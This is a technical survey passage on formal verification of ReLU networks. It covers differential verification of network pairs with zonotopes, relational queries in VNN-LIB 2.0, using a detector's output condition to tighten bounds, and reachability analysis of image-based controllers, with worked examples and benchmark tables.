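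*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) replaces the intervals with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus a weighted sum of terms that each vary between −1 and 1. For example, an input x₁ between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. Neurons share these terms, so their contributions can cancel. Each unstable ReLU adds a new term for its own error. VeryDiff carries one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. If the result doesn't decide the query, VeryDiff splits the input box and tries again. Because it splits only inputs, Teuber and colleagues don't claim it is complete.

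Zonotopes without the third component have the same problem as linear bounds. In the two-copy example, each copy's unstable ReLU adds an error of up to 0.25 in either direction, so subtracting the copies gives the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. Athavale and colleagues report [−1, 1] for this step because their worked example uses an error term twice as large.

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pairs of original and pruned networks, some of which were trained further after pruning. The table gives the number of pairs and input regions for which each tool proved equivalence. The speedup is VeryDiff's median advantage on queries that both tools solved.

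| Networks and property | Tool | Proofs | VeryDiff's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, outputs within ε | VeryDiff | 150 | |
| | alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 15 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 141 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 37 |
| Digits, outputs within ε | VeryDiff | 352 | |
| | alpha-beta-CROWN | 175 | 517 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 184 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 13 |
| Particle physics, same class when confident | VeryDiff | 77 | |
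| | alpha-beta-CROWN | 18 | 325 |

The 517-fold speedup may be exaggerated, because alpha-beta-CROWN spent 80% of its time on the digit queries refining neuron bounds. On those queries, alpha-beta-CROWN also found 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62, probably because it searches for them with dedicated attacks. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 aircraft queries and 457 digit queries, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

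The tools differ in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tracking the difference. A better test compares VeryDiff with and without its third zonotope, using the same code and splitting method. On the digit networks, the full version proved about 15 times as many queries.

The speedup shrinks as the networks' weights differ more, because the term (W′ − W″)h″ in the rule for linear layers grows with that difference and later layers multiply it. ReLU errors also accumulate in the difference zonotope as the networks get deeper.

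### Properties that leave no room for a difference

Tight bounds on the difference helped when the property limited the difference. But Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference made queries slower when the property only required both networks to choose the same class.

A bound on the difference between two networks' margins may not prove that they predict the same class. A margin is the score of one class minus the score of another. Suppose the bounds show that the margins of the original and pruned networks differ by at most 0.3. If the original network predicts a class with a margin of almost 0, the pruned network's margin could be about −0.3, which would change the class. The bound rules this out only if the original network's margin is greater than 0.3. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every form of differential verification, whatever bounds it uses.

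They therefore check agreement only on inputs for which the original network is confident. Classifiers usually convert scores into confidences with the softmax function, and a confidence of at least τ implies that the top score exceeds every other by at least

ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so the proof succeeds if the two networks' margins never differ by that much. For τ = 0.99 it is about 4.6. The particle-physics queries in the table use this property. It does not cover inputs on which the original network is less confident, so a proof with τ close to 1 may apply to very few inputs. On three of the networks, both VeryDiff and alpha-beta-CROWN proved the property only for confidences above 0.9999999.

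Even with a favourable property, verification still takes exponential time in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether the networks' outputs always stay within a given numerical distance of each other.

### Two different inputs to one network

Global robustness requires that any two similar inputs get the same answer. The query contains two copies of one network, so the weight difference W′ − W″ is zero everywhere, but Δh no longer starts at 0.

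In the running example, if each input differs by at most 0.1 between the copies, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2. Tracking the difference gives a bound of 0.3, linear bounds that use the limit on the input difference give 0.7, and subtracting the exact ranges still gives 2.

TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, adapts VeryDiff to such queries. The difficult part is describing the pairs of inputs. If both inputs use the same term ε₁, they are always equal and the verifier misses every other pair. If they use separate terms, they can differ by the whole input range, and the bounds become very loose. TwoSafe gives them one large shared term and a small private term each. For an input between 0 and 1 and a maximum difference of 0.1:

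```
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q′
x″ = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q″
```

The terms p, q′ and q″ each vary between −1 and 1. Every allowed pair can be written using these terms, and every choice of the three gives an allowed pair, as Athavale and colleagues proved with a proof assistant. TwoSafe splits the ranges of p, q′ and q″ instead of the inputs, because cutting both inputs at 0.5 would lose the pair 0.49 and 0.51. The resulting cases overlap slightly.

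Earlier work on this property, by some of the same people, gave two copies of a network to Marabou and tested networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLUs in one layer and another with six layers of 50 ReLUs each. Each query contains two copies of the network, so the solver had to consider 1,000 and 600 ReLUs.

The table gives some of the successful proofs for pairs of inputs that differ by at most 0.001. Each proof shows that if one input gets a confidence above the threshold, the other gets the same class.

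| Network | Inputs | ReLUs per copy | Confidence above | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16 | 2 × 40 | 0.9 | 0.7 s |
| Aircraft | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.99 | 182 s |
| Aircraft | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.7 | 6,742 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 s |

The older method ran out of memory on the activity network and timed out on both aircraft queries. On the particle network, it reported false counterexamples at a confidence of 0.9 because its approximation of softmax is too coarse. Part of TwoSafe's advantage therefore comes from its closer approximation of softmax.

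The 500-ReLU network was easier to verify than expected for its size. It was trained with a penalty on large weights, and TwoSafe needed no splits for any of the proofs on it. When the maximum difference between the inputs rose to 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the property only at a confidence threshold of 0.99, and it ran out of time or memory at lower thresholds.

Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker property, which requires agreement only if both inputs get a confident answer. A counterexample must then change the margin by at least 2 ln(τ/(1 − τ)), twice as much as before, so looser bounds are enough to prove the property. They proved it on the aircraft network down to a confidence of 0.6, but the proof took 168,798 splits. The aircraft results are also far from covering every flight situation, because three of the five inputs vary only within narrow ranges. Athavale and colleagues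 found no input in the verified region that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantees may not apply to any input there.

### Several runs of the same network

RaVeN, an incomplete tool from 2024, also computes bounds on the difference between matching neurons in two runs of one network. RABBit, from the same research group, adds branching and checks whether a single change, applied to every image in a set, can make the network misclassify all of them, so the query needs a copy of the network for each image.

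SABRE, the method described earlier that splits on the relation between matching neurons, starts with RaVeN and then splits queries by the sign of Δz. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* reports results on 817 queries, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN solved 115 queries and SABRE solved another 204, about 39% in total. The image classifiers had at least 1,034 neurons, which made them larger than TwoSafe's networks, but no pixel in either input could differ from the same starting image by more than 12/256.

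On the aircraft networks, SABRE solved 67 queries that RaVeN could not, while two versions that split individual neurons solved 12 and 9. On the CIFAR-10 image classifier, SABRE solved 23 such queries and the other two versions solved 28 and 31. Most of the gap on CIFAR-10 came from queries in which the two images differed by at most 1/256 per pixel. The bounds on Δz are already narrow in these queries, so splitting them removes little error, and the many unstable ReLUs in each copy contribute more.

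Another experiment made more ReLUs unstable by letting a growing share of a digit image's pixels vary. With an average of 17 unstable ReLUs out of 2,068, the three splitting methods each solved 39 to 41 of 45 queries. With 406 unstable, SABRE solved 24 and the other two solved 15 and 17.

### A detector beside a controller

None of these methods transfers easily to the stop-sign query. The detector and the driving network usually have different depths. Even if the depths were equal, there would be no reason to expect the tenth neuron of one to resemble the tenth neuron of the other, so W′ − W″ would be about as large as the weights themselves. The property also doesn't compare the outputs numerically, so a bound on the detector's "yes" score minus the driving network's "decelerate" score would prove nothing about whether the car brakes.

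Some equivalence-checking tools don't rely on the networks having similar weights. NNEquiv follows sets of inputs through both networks and relies heavily on linear programs, and MILPEquiv encodes both networks as one mixed-integer program. Neither performed well in the tests by Teuber and colleagues. On the aircraft networks, NNEquiv proved 37 queries and MILPEquiv proved 16, while VeryDiff proved 150. These tools also check whether two networks give matching outputs, which isn't the property in the stop-sign query.

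*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) allows larger differences in structure. Its system, Emerge, puts the computation graphs of two implementations into one graph and groups the nodes that it can show to be equal. It uses rewrite rules, each of which states that one arrangement of operations computes the same result as another. The two graphs can therefore divide the computation differently, which a method that pairs neurons by position could not handle. But the rules establish exact equality between parts of two programs for the same function. A stop-sign detector and a driving network compute different functions, so they may have no equal nodes beyond the input.

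For a pair like this, the practical option is to keep linear bounds on both networks in terms of the shared image, as in the brightness example. This works for any two networks and preserves the linear part of their dependence. However, each network's ReLU errors remain separate, and in deep networks those errors may be most of the looseness. The verifier can also use the detector's "yes" as a constraint on the image.

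Xie and colleagues advise keeping the specification network unlike the checked network, but similarity between the two would make the query easier to solve. It would also make the proof less informative. A compromise might be to build both networks on the same early layers. The query would then need only one copy of those layers, but any error in them would affect both answers.

### Declaring related networks in VNN-LIB 2.0

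A verifier can use the relation between two networks only if it has information about that relation. When a user merges two copies of a network into one model file, the resulting graph doesn't record which neurons correspond. A solver could try to match the neurons by comparing weights, but the merging tool may have combined or rearranged layers. Most solvers treat the merged graph as one wide network.

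VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the query state the relation. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its formal foundations in May 2026. The example with one changed weight looks like this, leaving out the version line and the limits on the inputs:

```
(declare-network original
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
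(declare-network changed
  (isomorphic-to original)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.2)
            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.2)))
```

The last assertion describes a counterexample, where the outputs differ by more than 0.2. Networks declared `isomorphic-to` each other have the same graph but can differ in weights and number formats, so a user can compare a network with its lower-precision version. For two runs of one network, the user writes `equal-to` instead, and both names must refer to the same model file, not just to files that compute the same function.

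With `equal-to`, a solver can compute the bounds on each neuron once and use them for both copies if the copies have the same input region. With `isomorphic-to`, the bounds on one network don't automatically hold for the other, but the declaration identifies which neurons to pair. The solver still has to use the assertions to establish that the inputs are equal and that the difference therefore starts at 0. Roy and colleagues expect the declarations to improve efficiency drastically but give no measurements.

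Isomorphic networks can have very different weights. A network and its lightly retrained version are isomorphic, but so are two networks with the same architecture that were trained separately from different random starting weights. Neurons in the separately trained networks may compute similar things in a different order, as in the example with the swapped neurons, and then pairing them by position helps little. The format also has no way to declare a partial match, such as a detector and a controller that share their first five layers. A user who builds them that way would have to put the shared layers in a separate model and connect the rest to it with assertions.

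## Using the specification network's answer to narrow the search

A counterexample to the stop-sign property must be a picture on which the detector outputs "yes". The verifier can ignore every other picture, and a smaller input region gives tighter bounds on the driving network. Adding a network can therefore make a proof easier as well as harder, if the verifier propagates the condition on the detector's output back to the input.

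Suppose a detector g reads the same two inputs as the two-ReLU network and outputs "yes" exactly when x₁ ≤ 0.5. The property is:

if g(x) = "yes", then y ≤ 1.8.

Over the whole input square, linear bounds give y ≤ 2.5, and y really does reach 2, so no bound that ignores g can prove the property. With the condition, x₁ only runs from 0 to 0.5. The input to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) then lies between −1 and 0.5, its upper line becomes (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3, and

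y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3 = (4x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)/3 ≤ 5/3.

This proves the property without a split. The true maximum is 1.5, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.

The gain comes partly from the smaller region in the last step and partly from the ReLU's tighter limits. If the verifier kept the old upper line and used the condition only in the last step, its bound would be 1.75. A verifier that doesn't use the condition when computing bounds can still finish by cutting the input box at x₁ = 0.5, since g outputs "no" on one side and y ≤ 5/3 on the other. But it has to find that cut, which is much harder when the input has hundreds of pixels.

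### From "yes" to a linear constraint

A trained detector has ReLUs of its own, so its "yes" is rarely a simple limit on one input. Let s(x) be its "yes" score minus its "no" score, so that it outputs "yes" when s(x) ≥ 0. Bound propagation gives a linear upper bound s(x) ≤ a·x + c over the box, so every "yes" input satisfies

a·x + c ≥ 0.

This constraint keeps all the "yes" inputs and usually some "no" inputs. It has to come from the upper bound on s, because a constraint from the lower bound could discard "yes" inputs, including counterexamples.

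For example, the detector s(x) = ReLU(0.75 − x₁) − 0.25 also outputs "yes" exactly when x₁ ≤ 0.5. The input to its ReLU lies between −0.25 and 0.75, so the ReLU is unstable, and its upper line gives s ≤ 0.5 − 0.75x₁. The resulting constraint is x₁ ≤ 2/3, which gives a bound on y of 1.93, still too high. But the ReLU's input is now at least 0.08, so it is stable, and a second pass gives s = 0.5 − x₁ exactly. The constraint tightens to x₁ ≤ 0.5 and the bound on y falls to 5/3.

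The checked network also constrains the search, because a counterexample must have y > 1.8. Combined with the original bound y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, this requires x₁ > 0.53. Since x₁ ≤ 2/3, only the strip 0.53 < x₁ ≤ 2/3 remains. On the second pass, the verifier finds that g always outputs "no" on this strip, so there is no counterexample. Each network's condition shrinks the region on which the verifier has to bound the other network.

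Competition queries already contain the conditions in a suitable form. Ladner and colleagues describe each specification as a list of alternatives, where a counterexample must meet every condition in at least one alternative. All three alternatives of the stop-sign query include the detector's "yes", so a verifier can tighten bounds using that condition and reuse them for all three. Bounds that also rely on a particular wrong command hold only for the alternative with that command.

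If the detector's condition alone leaves no inputs, the property holds trivially, and a verifier could warn the user.

### Tightening the limits on every neuron

INVPROP, the algorithm that Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced, applies an output condition to the bounds on inputs and hidden neurons. For any quantity q(x) in the query and any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

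(largest q on "yes" inputs) ≤ (largest q + γs on the whole box).

This holds because γs is never negative on a "yes" input. The right-hand side no longer contains the condition, so ordinary bound propagation can handle it. Setting γ = 0 ignores the condition. To find a better value, the method adjusts γ by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the ReLUs' linear lower bounds.

With s = 0.5 − x₁, the bound on y is 2.5 at γ = 0 and 1.75 at γ = 1.5, where the x₁ terms cancel. Applying the same method to the ReLU input x₁ − x₂ with γ = 1 lowers its upper bound from 1 to 0.5. Bounding y again with this tighter input bound and γ = 4/3 gives 5/3.

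In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's bounds depend only on the layers before it. With an output condition they also depend on later layers, so tightening one neuron's bounds can tighten any other's. INVPROP sweeps from the last layer back to the input and repeats until the bounds stop improving. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the output must lie between 1 and 1.02. The input range limits the first ReLU's input to [−2, 2], and the output condition alone only shows that it is at most 1.02. Together they limit it to [0, 0.01].

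However, the computation grows with the square of the network's depth, while ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. To reduce the computation, the user can apply the condition only to layers near the output.

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to alpha-beta-CROWN and tested it on ordinary robustness queries, where the only condition is that the classifier makes a mistake. On four networks that classify digits, with 50 images each, the number of proofs rose from 149 to 154. The average time fell on three of the networks and rose on the fourth, from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds. DeepSRGR, an older tool that used the same condition through a linear programming solver, averaged between 781 and 8,960 seconds per image. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, the initial bounds left 116 queries unresolved. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 48 of them within five minutes each, and using the condition on the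 last two hidden layers solved six more that had timed out.

The gain was far larger when the input region was wide and had few dimensions. For a controller with two inputs, Kotha and colleagues bounded the set of states that lead to an obstacle ten steps later. Their bound was 1.46 times the size of the true set and took 18 seconds to compute, while the best earlier method took 43 seconds and gave a bound about 4,000 times the true size. A stop-sign query over all images also has a wide input region, but far more than two inputs.

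### Shrinking the input box

A simpler method uses a linear constraint to shrink the input box, then evaluates the bounds on the smaller box. To find a new limit on one input, the verifier sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for that input. The limit x₁ > 0.53 came from this calculation, with x₂ set to 1.

*Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping. For each constraint, clipping takes time proportional to the number of inputs and gives the smallest box that contains every allowed point. The verifier then evaluates its existing linear bounds over the new box instead of computing new ones. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case instead of 10.

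The constraints need almost no extra computation. Linear bounds that fail to decide a case often still prove that part of the box is safe. Input-splitting verifiers normally discard this information, but *Clip-and-Verify* keeps it as a constraint and applies it to both halves after the next split.

Replacing the constraint with a box can make the bounds much looser. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 removes half of the input square [0, 1]², but the smallest box around the remaining half is the whole square. The upper bound on the input to ReLU(x₁ + x₂) therefore stays at 2 instead of dropping to 1.

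Complete clipping avoids this loss by bounding selected neurons directly under the constraint. It uses the same calculation with γ as INVPROP, but s is already linear, so the bound changes slope at only a few values of γ. The algorithm sorts these values and picks the best one exactly, in time proportional to n log n for n inputs. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which may miss the best combination. On one aircraft query, each calculation took 0.0028 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for a full linear program, and the average error was 0.00085.

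CORA uses zonotopes for the same purpose, as Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, describe. The zonotopes for the inputs and outputs share terms, so a condition on an output is also a condition on the inputs. For the detector with one ReLU, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and

s = (1 − 12ε₁ + 3ε₃)/32,

where ε₃ is the ReLU's error term. The easiest way to satisfy s ≥ 0 is to set ε₃ = 1, which leaves ε₁ ≤ 1/3, or x₁ ≤ 2/3, the same limit as from linear bounds. CORA shrinks the range of each input term in this way, computes a new zonotope on the smaller set, and repeats. Koller and colleagues used eight repetitions after each split.

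One round of this search takes time of order κq³ + ξpq², where κ is the number of layers, q is the number of terms in the output zonotope, ξ is the number of splits and p is the number of output conditions. The κq³ part is the zonotope propagation, which the verifier has to compute anyway. A stacked query increases q because both networks add error terms.

The shrunken ranges are approximate, but computing exact ones is rarely worthwhile. On 45 aircraft queries, exact ranges reduced the average number of cases from 277.6 to 277.0 and raised the average time from 1 second to 823 seconds.

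### Fewer cases, but more work on each

*Clip-and-Verify* includes a benchmark on Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable. The table gives the number of cases and the total time for the queries that each version proved. Relaxed clipping here includes applying constraints after the next split.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
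|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Database and other systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the Lyapunov benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%, so each remaining case took about 20 times as long. All three versions proved the same 40 queries. On the database benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took 80% longer than no clipping. The only additional proof in the table was one aircraft query.

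The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so different machines may explain part of the gap. Another test on the Lyapunov benchmark avoids this problem by changing only the share of neurons that complete clipping refined. Raising that share from zero to five sixths cut the cases from 18.1 million to 1.7 million and the time from 13.4 to 8.7 seconds.

A set of harder stability problems is closer to the stop-sign rule, because the property has to hold only where the Lyapunov function V(x) is within a narrow band, inside a much larger box of states. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, the band was 0.2 to 0.20001. Without clipping, the verifier ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after 1.1 billion cases. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

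The condition on V plays the same role as a detector's "yes", and V can itself be a neural network. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this condition from that of the property's other constraints, so the improvement from the condition alone is unknown.

CORA's refinement reduced the average number of cases on all eight benchmarks that Koller and colleagues tried, but it did not always save time. These results compare only queries that CORA solved both with and without refinement:

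| Benchmark | Cases without → with | Average time without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and digit classifier | 64.8 → 6.4 | 0.6 → 0.2 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 38.0 → 31.5 | 0.4 → 0.7 s |

Koller and colleagues note that plain input splitting is already fast on the two aircraft benchmarks. The largest relative reduction was on a series query, in which the generator feeds a digit classifier. The refinement carries the condition "the classifier is wrong" back through both networks to the latent vector, so it can pass through an interface between networks.

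### Where the condition stops helping

The constraint removes part of a box only if the linear upper bound on s is negative somewhere in that box. For a deep detector and a region that contains every possible image, the bound could easily be positive everywhere, and then the constraint has no effect. Splitting the query tightens the detector's bounds, so the constraint may start to help, but by then the verifier may already have many cases open.

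Splitting the detector's ReLUs also produces constraints. If a case requires z ≤ 0, any linear lower bound on z must also be at most 0, which limits the inputs. *Clip-and-Verify* used such constraints on image classifiers and raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on one benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another. Each query allowed only small changes to a single image, so the initial bounds were much tighter than they would be over all images.

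A scattered "yes" region causes a different problem, because linear constraints that apply together always describe a convex region. If g outputs "yes" for x₁ ≤ 0.1 and for x₁ ≥ 0.9, any set of linear constraints that keeps both parts must also keep everything between them. The verifier has to separate the parts by splitting before the condition can exclude the middle.

Kotha and colleagues encountered this problem with a network trained to recognise inputs unlike its training data. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of 200 neurons and three outputs, two for classes of familiar data and one for unfamiliar data. They wanted to enclose the inputs that the network confidently treats as familiar. This condition compares the larger of the two class scores with the third score. Because the maximum isn't linear, they encoded it with an extra ReLU layer.

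The training data formed two clusters, and the region was not convex. INVPROP enclosed it in a set 4.39 times its size, using 40 straight boundaries. A mixed-integer solver with the same number of boundaries reduced the ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes, while INVPROP took 4 seconds. Most of INVPROP's excess therefore came from loose bounds, and the rest came from enclosing the region in a single convex shape. INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.14 in 12 seconds after the inputs were divided into four boxes, which is practical with only two inputs.

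Having many inputs also weakens relaxed clipping, even if the condition is exactly linear. Suppose a detector outputs "yes" when the average brightness of a 784-pixel image is at most 0.25. This excludes almost all possible images, but any single pixel can still be fully bright if the others are dark, so the box doesn't shrink. Complete clipping and INVPROP can still use the condition to lower the upper limit of a neuron that computes the average of all the pixels from 1 to 0.25, but they can't tighten the limits of a neuron that reads only one pixel.

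None of the three papers tests a query in which a learned detector's "yes" restricts the inputs for another network. The experiment with unfamiliar data comes closest, but Kotha and colleagues only enclosed the detector's region and did not check a second network on inputs from that region.

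## Generators, controllers and repeated steps in one chain

Putting a generator in front of an image network adds layers and ReLUs to the query, but it can reduce the number of inputs enough for the verifier to split them. When the second network is a controller, the chain repeats because each command changes the next camera image. A proof about a whole manoeuvre has to cover every repetition.

### More ReLUs, fewer inputs

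In the aircraft-taxiing query, the controller takes an 8 × 16 pixel image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The generator in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* has four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each, so it adds 1,024 ReLUs to a controller whose last two hidden layers have only eight each. But it reduces the inputs from 128 pixels to four variables: the true distance and heading, and two latent variables for everything else in the picture.

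The proof divided the ranges of distance and heading into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search split the four inputs until it had found the smallest and largest steering angles to within 0.0001. The equations of motion then gave the set of cells that the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

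Several simplifications made this possible. The researchers simplified the camera images, which were originally 200 × 360 pixels in colour. They trained a convolutional generator and then a plain ReLU network to imitate it, because most verifiers at the time needed plain layers. They also cut the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced odd images near the ends of the original range.

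The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so they also measured how much of the real runway it reproduces. For each of the 10,000 training images, they searched for the closest image in the generator's output. The generator in the proof came fairly close. A second one, trained as a standard adversarial network, seemed to produce only the stretches of runway between the centre-line dashes, so a proof with it would have left out every image that shows a dash.

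Generators can also produce images that should not be in the query. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, joined a generator of handwritten digits to a classifier and showed five people 100 of the generated digits. Four were unrecognisable or misidentified. A property that covers every image from this generator could fail on one of those four, even with a perfect classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore required only a high probability of correct answers, which they estimated by sampling. Full robustness checks were infeasible because each took up to a few minutes and they needed tens of thousands.

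### Following one line through both networks

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) reduced the input region to one dimension. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent vectors and considered every point on the straight line between them. A decoder turns each point into a face at an intermediate angle, and a second network detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young". The property to verify is that the detected attributes stay the same along the whole line.

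A ReLU network bends a straight line into a chain of straight segments, so a verifier can follow it exactly:

1. Cut each segment wherever a ReLU in the next layer switches between on and off.
2. Compute the endpoints of the resulting pieces after that layer. Each piece is still straight, so the endpoints determine it.
3. Repeat for every layer of both networks.

The number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, like the pieces of the tent map. ApproxLine, the approximate version, replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes, bounds the boxes with intervals and keeps the longer segments exact. In one example, a ReLU layer turns four segments into six, and a single box then replaces five of them.

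The decoder and detector had almost 99,000 neurons between them. On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, ApproxLine bounded, to within 0.002 on average, the fraction of the line on which an attribute stayed correct, in under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of graphics memory. It fit in memory on smaller digit networks but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

Two zonotope methods proved nothing on the digit networks because of the convex-hull problem at an image interface. Any convex set that contains the images at both ends of the line also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is two pictures laid over each other.

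ApproxLine avoids that problem, but a line covers only a tiny part of a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions. Later verifiers usually take a box of latent vectors and split it into smaller ones. Splitting also reduces the convex-hull error, because the images from a small latent box are more alike and their hull contains less space filled with meaningless images.

Wu and colleagues, whose generator adds changes such as fog or blur to a picture, faced a different obstacle. Many generators use sigmoid functions, for example to keep pixel values within range, and the verifiers available in 2022 bounded sigmoids poorly. Their method started from a rough relaxation and refined it only where it produced a false counterexample. Sigmoids are now fairly routine, and the bounding library behind alpha-beta-CROWN handles them and the similar tanh function directly.

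### Leaving out the pixels

The interface causes less trouble if the query doesn't contain an image. In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021), Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier and a generative model to share one encoder, which turns an image into a latent vector. The classifier's remaining layers take that vector as input. To check whether a change such as the angle of a face can alter the classification, the verifier changes the latent vector and bounds only those remaining layers, without needing the generative model or the encoder.

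At the same verified accuracy of 88% on ImageNet photographs, classifiers trained this way tolerated changes about 25% larger, measured in pixels, than classifiers with certified training on pixels. The gains on the other three datasets were 19% to 24%.

The proof covers less than one that includes the whole classifier. It shows that nearby latent vectors get the same answer, but it doesn't show that the encoder maps a turned face to a nearby vector. The approach also requires control over the classifier's training, so it doesn't work for a network that has already been trained.

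### Why errors build up when the chain repeats

A controller's command changes the vehicle's state, which determines the next image. To prove that the vehicle stays safe for 20 steps, a verifier needs each step's reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at that step.

Recursive analysis takes one step at a time. It bounds the next state, puts a box around the result, and starts the following step from that box. Suppose the controller and the equations of motion together update two state variables as follows:

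```
next x₁ = 0.6(x₁ + x₂)
next x₂ = 0.6(x₁ − x₂)
```

If both variables start between −1 and 1, both lie between −1.2 and 1.2 after one step, and these limits are exact. Starting the second step from that box gives limits of ±1.44. But substituting the first step into the second shows that each variable is 0.72 times its starting value, so the true limits are ±0.72. The boxes grow by 20% at every step while the true set shrinks. After 20 steps, the box limits are ±38 and the true limits are about ±0.04.

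The error comes entirely from the box at each interface, which discards the dependence between x₁ and x₂. If the verifier analyses two steps as a single query and draws a box only after the second, it gets ±0.72, then ±0.52, and so on, with no error.

*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) describes one-shot analysis, which joins all the steps into one long network and bounds the final state directly from the initial box. The verifier can also join a few steps at a time. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats the number of joined steps as a setting and notes that one step is the common choice, although more steps give tighter bounds.

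Joining steps makes each query larger. With a controller of 100 ReLUs and 20 time steps, recursive analysis solves 20 queries of 100 ReLUs each, while one-shot analysis solves a single query of 2,000. If 30 ReLUs are unstable at each step, the maximum number of cases rises from about 2 × 10¹⁰ across the 20 queries to about 10¹⁸⁰ in the single query. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses recursive analysis for this reason. The resulting sets may be too large, but each query encodes the controller only a few times.

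The same growth affects methods that compute reachable sets exactly. For controlled systems with recurrent networks, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the exact description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs over all time steps. To keep the description below a chosen size, the method replaces some of these ReLUs with triangle relaxations, which makes the computed sets somewhat looser.

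### Unrolling the taxiing and braking loops

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) tests how much this helps when the chain includes an image generator. It starts from the taxiing system and the original method, which loses information in two places.

The first loss of precision occurs within a single step. The original method finds the range of steering angles for a cell and then combines the largest heading error with the largest steering angle. A working controller steers back towards the centre, so those two extremes rarely occur together. Cai and colleagues avoid this with a method they call composition, which adds the equations of motion to the chain so that the verifier bounds the next state directly.

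The second loss occurs between steps, when the method replaces the reachable set with all the grid cells it touches. Unrolling reduces this loss by joining several steps before returning to the grid.

Composition did not work with alpha-beta-CROWN on this system. The equations of motion include the tangent of the steering angle, which is unbounded at 90 degrees, and the first rough bounds on that angle extended past 90 degrees. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, which computes the exact output set of a ReLU network in pieces and tracks how each piece depends on the input.

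| Taxiing method | Cells after two steps from one cell | Cells once the set stops changing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 h |
| Composition, two steps joined | 25 | 240 | 3,955 h |

The original method's final set is 175% larger than the one from two joined steps, and the extra size can make a proof fail. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the grid cells, they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway only with the two-step version.

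However, joining two steps took 77 times as long, raising the average time over the 16,384 cells from about 11 seconds to about 14 minutes per cell. The number of linear pieces can multiply when networks run in series, and an exact method has to follow all of them. Three joined steps were not tried.

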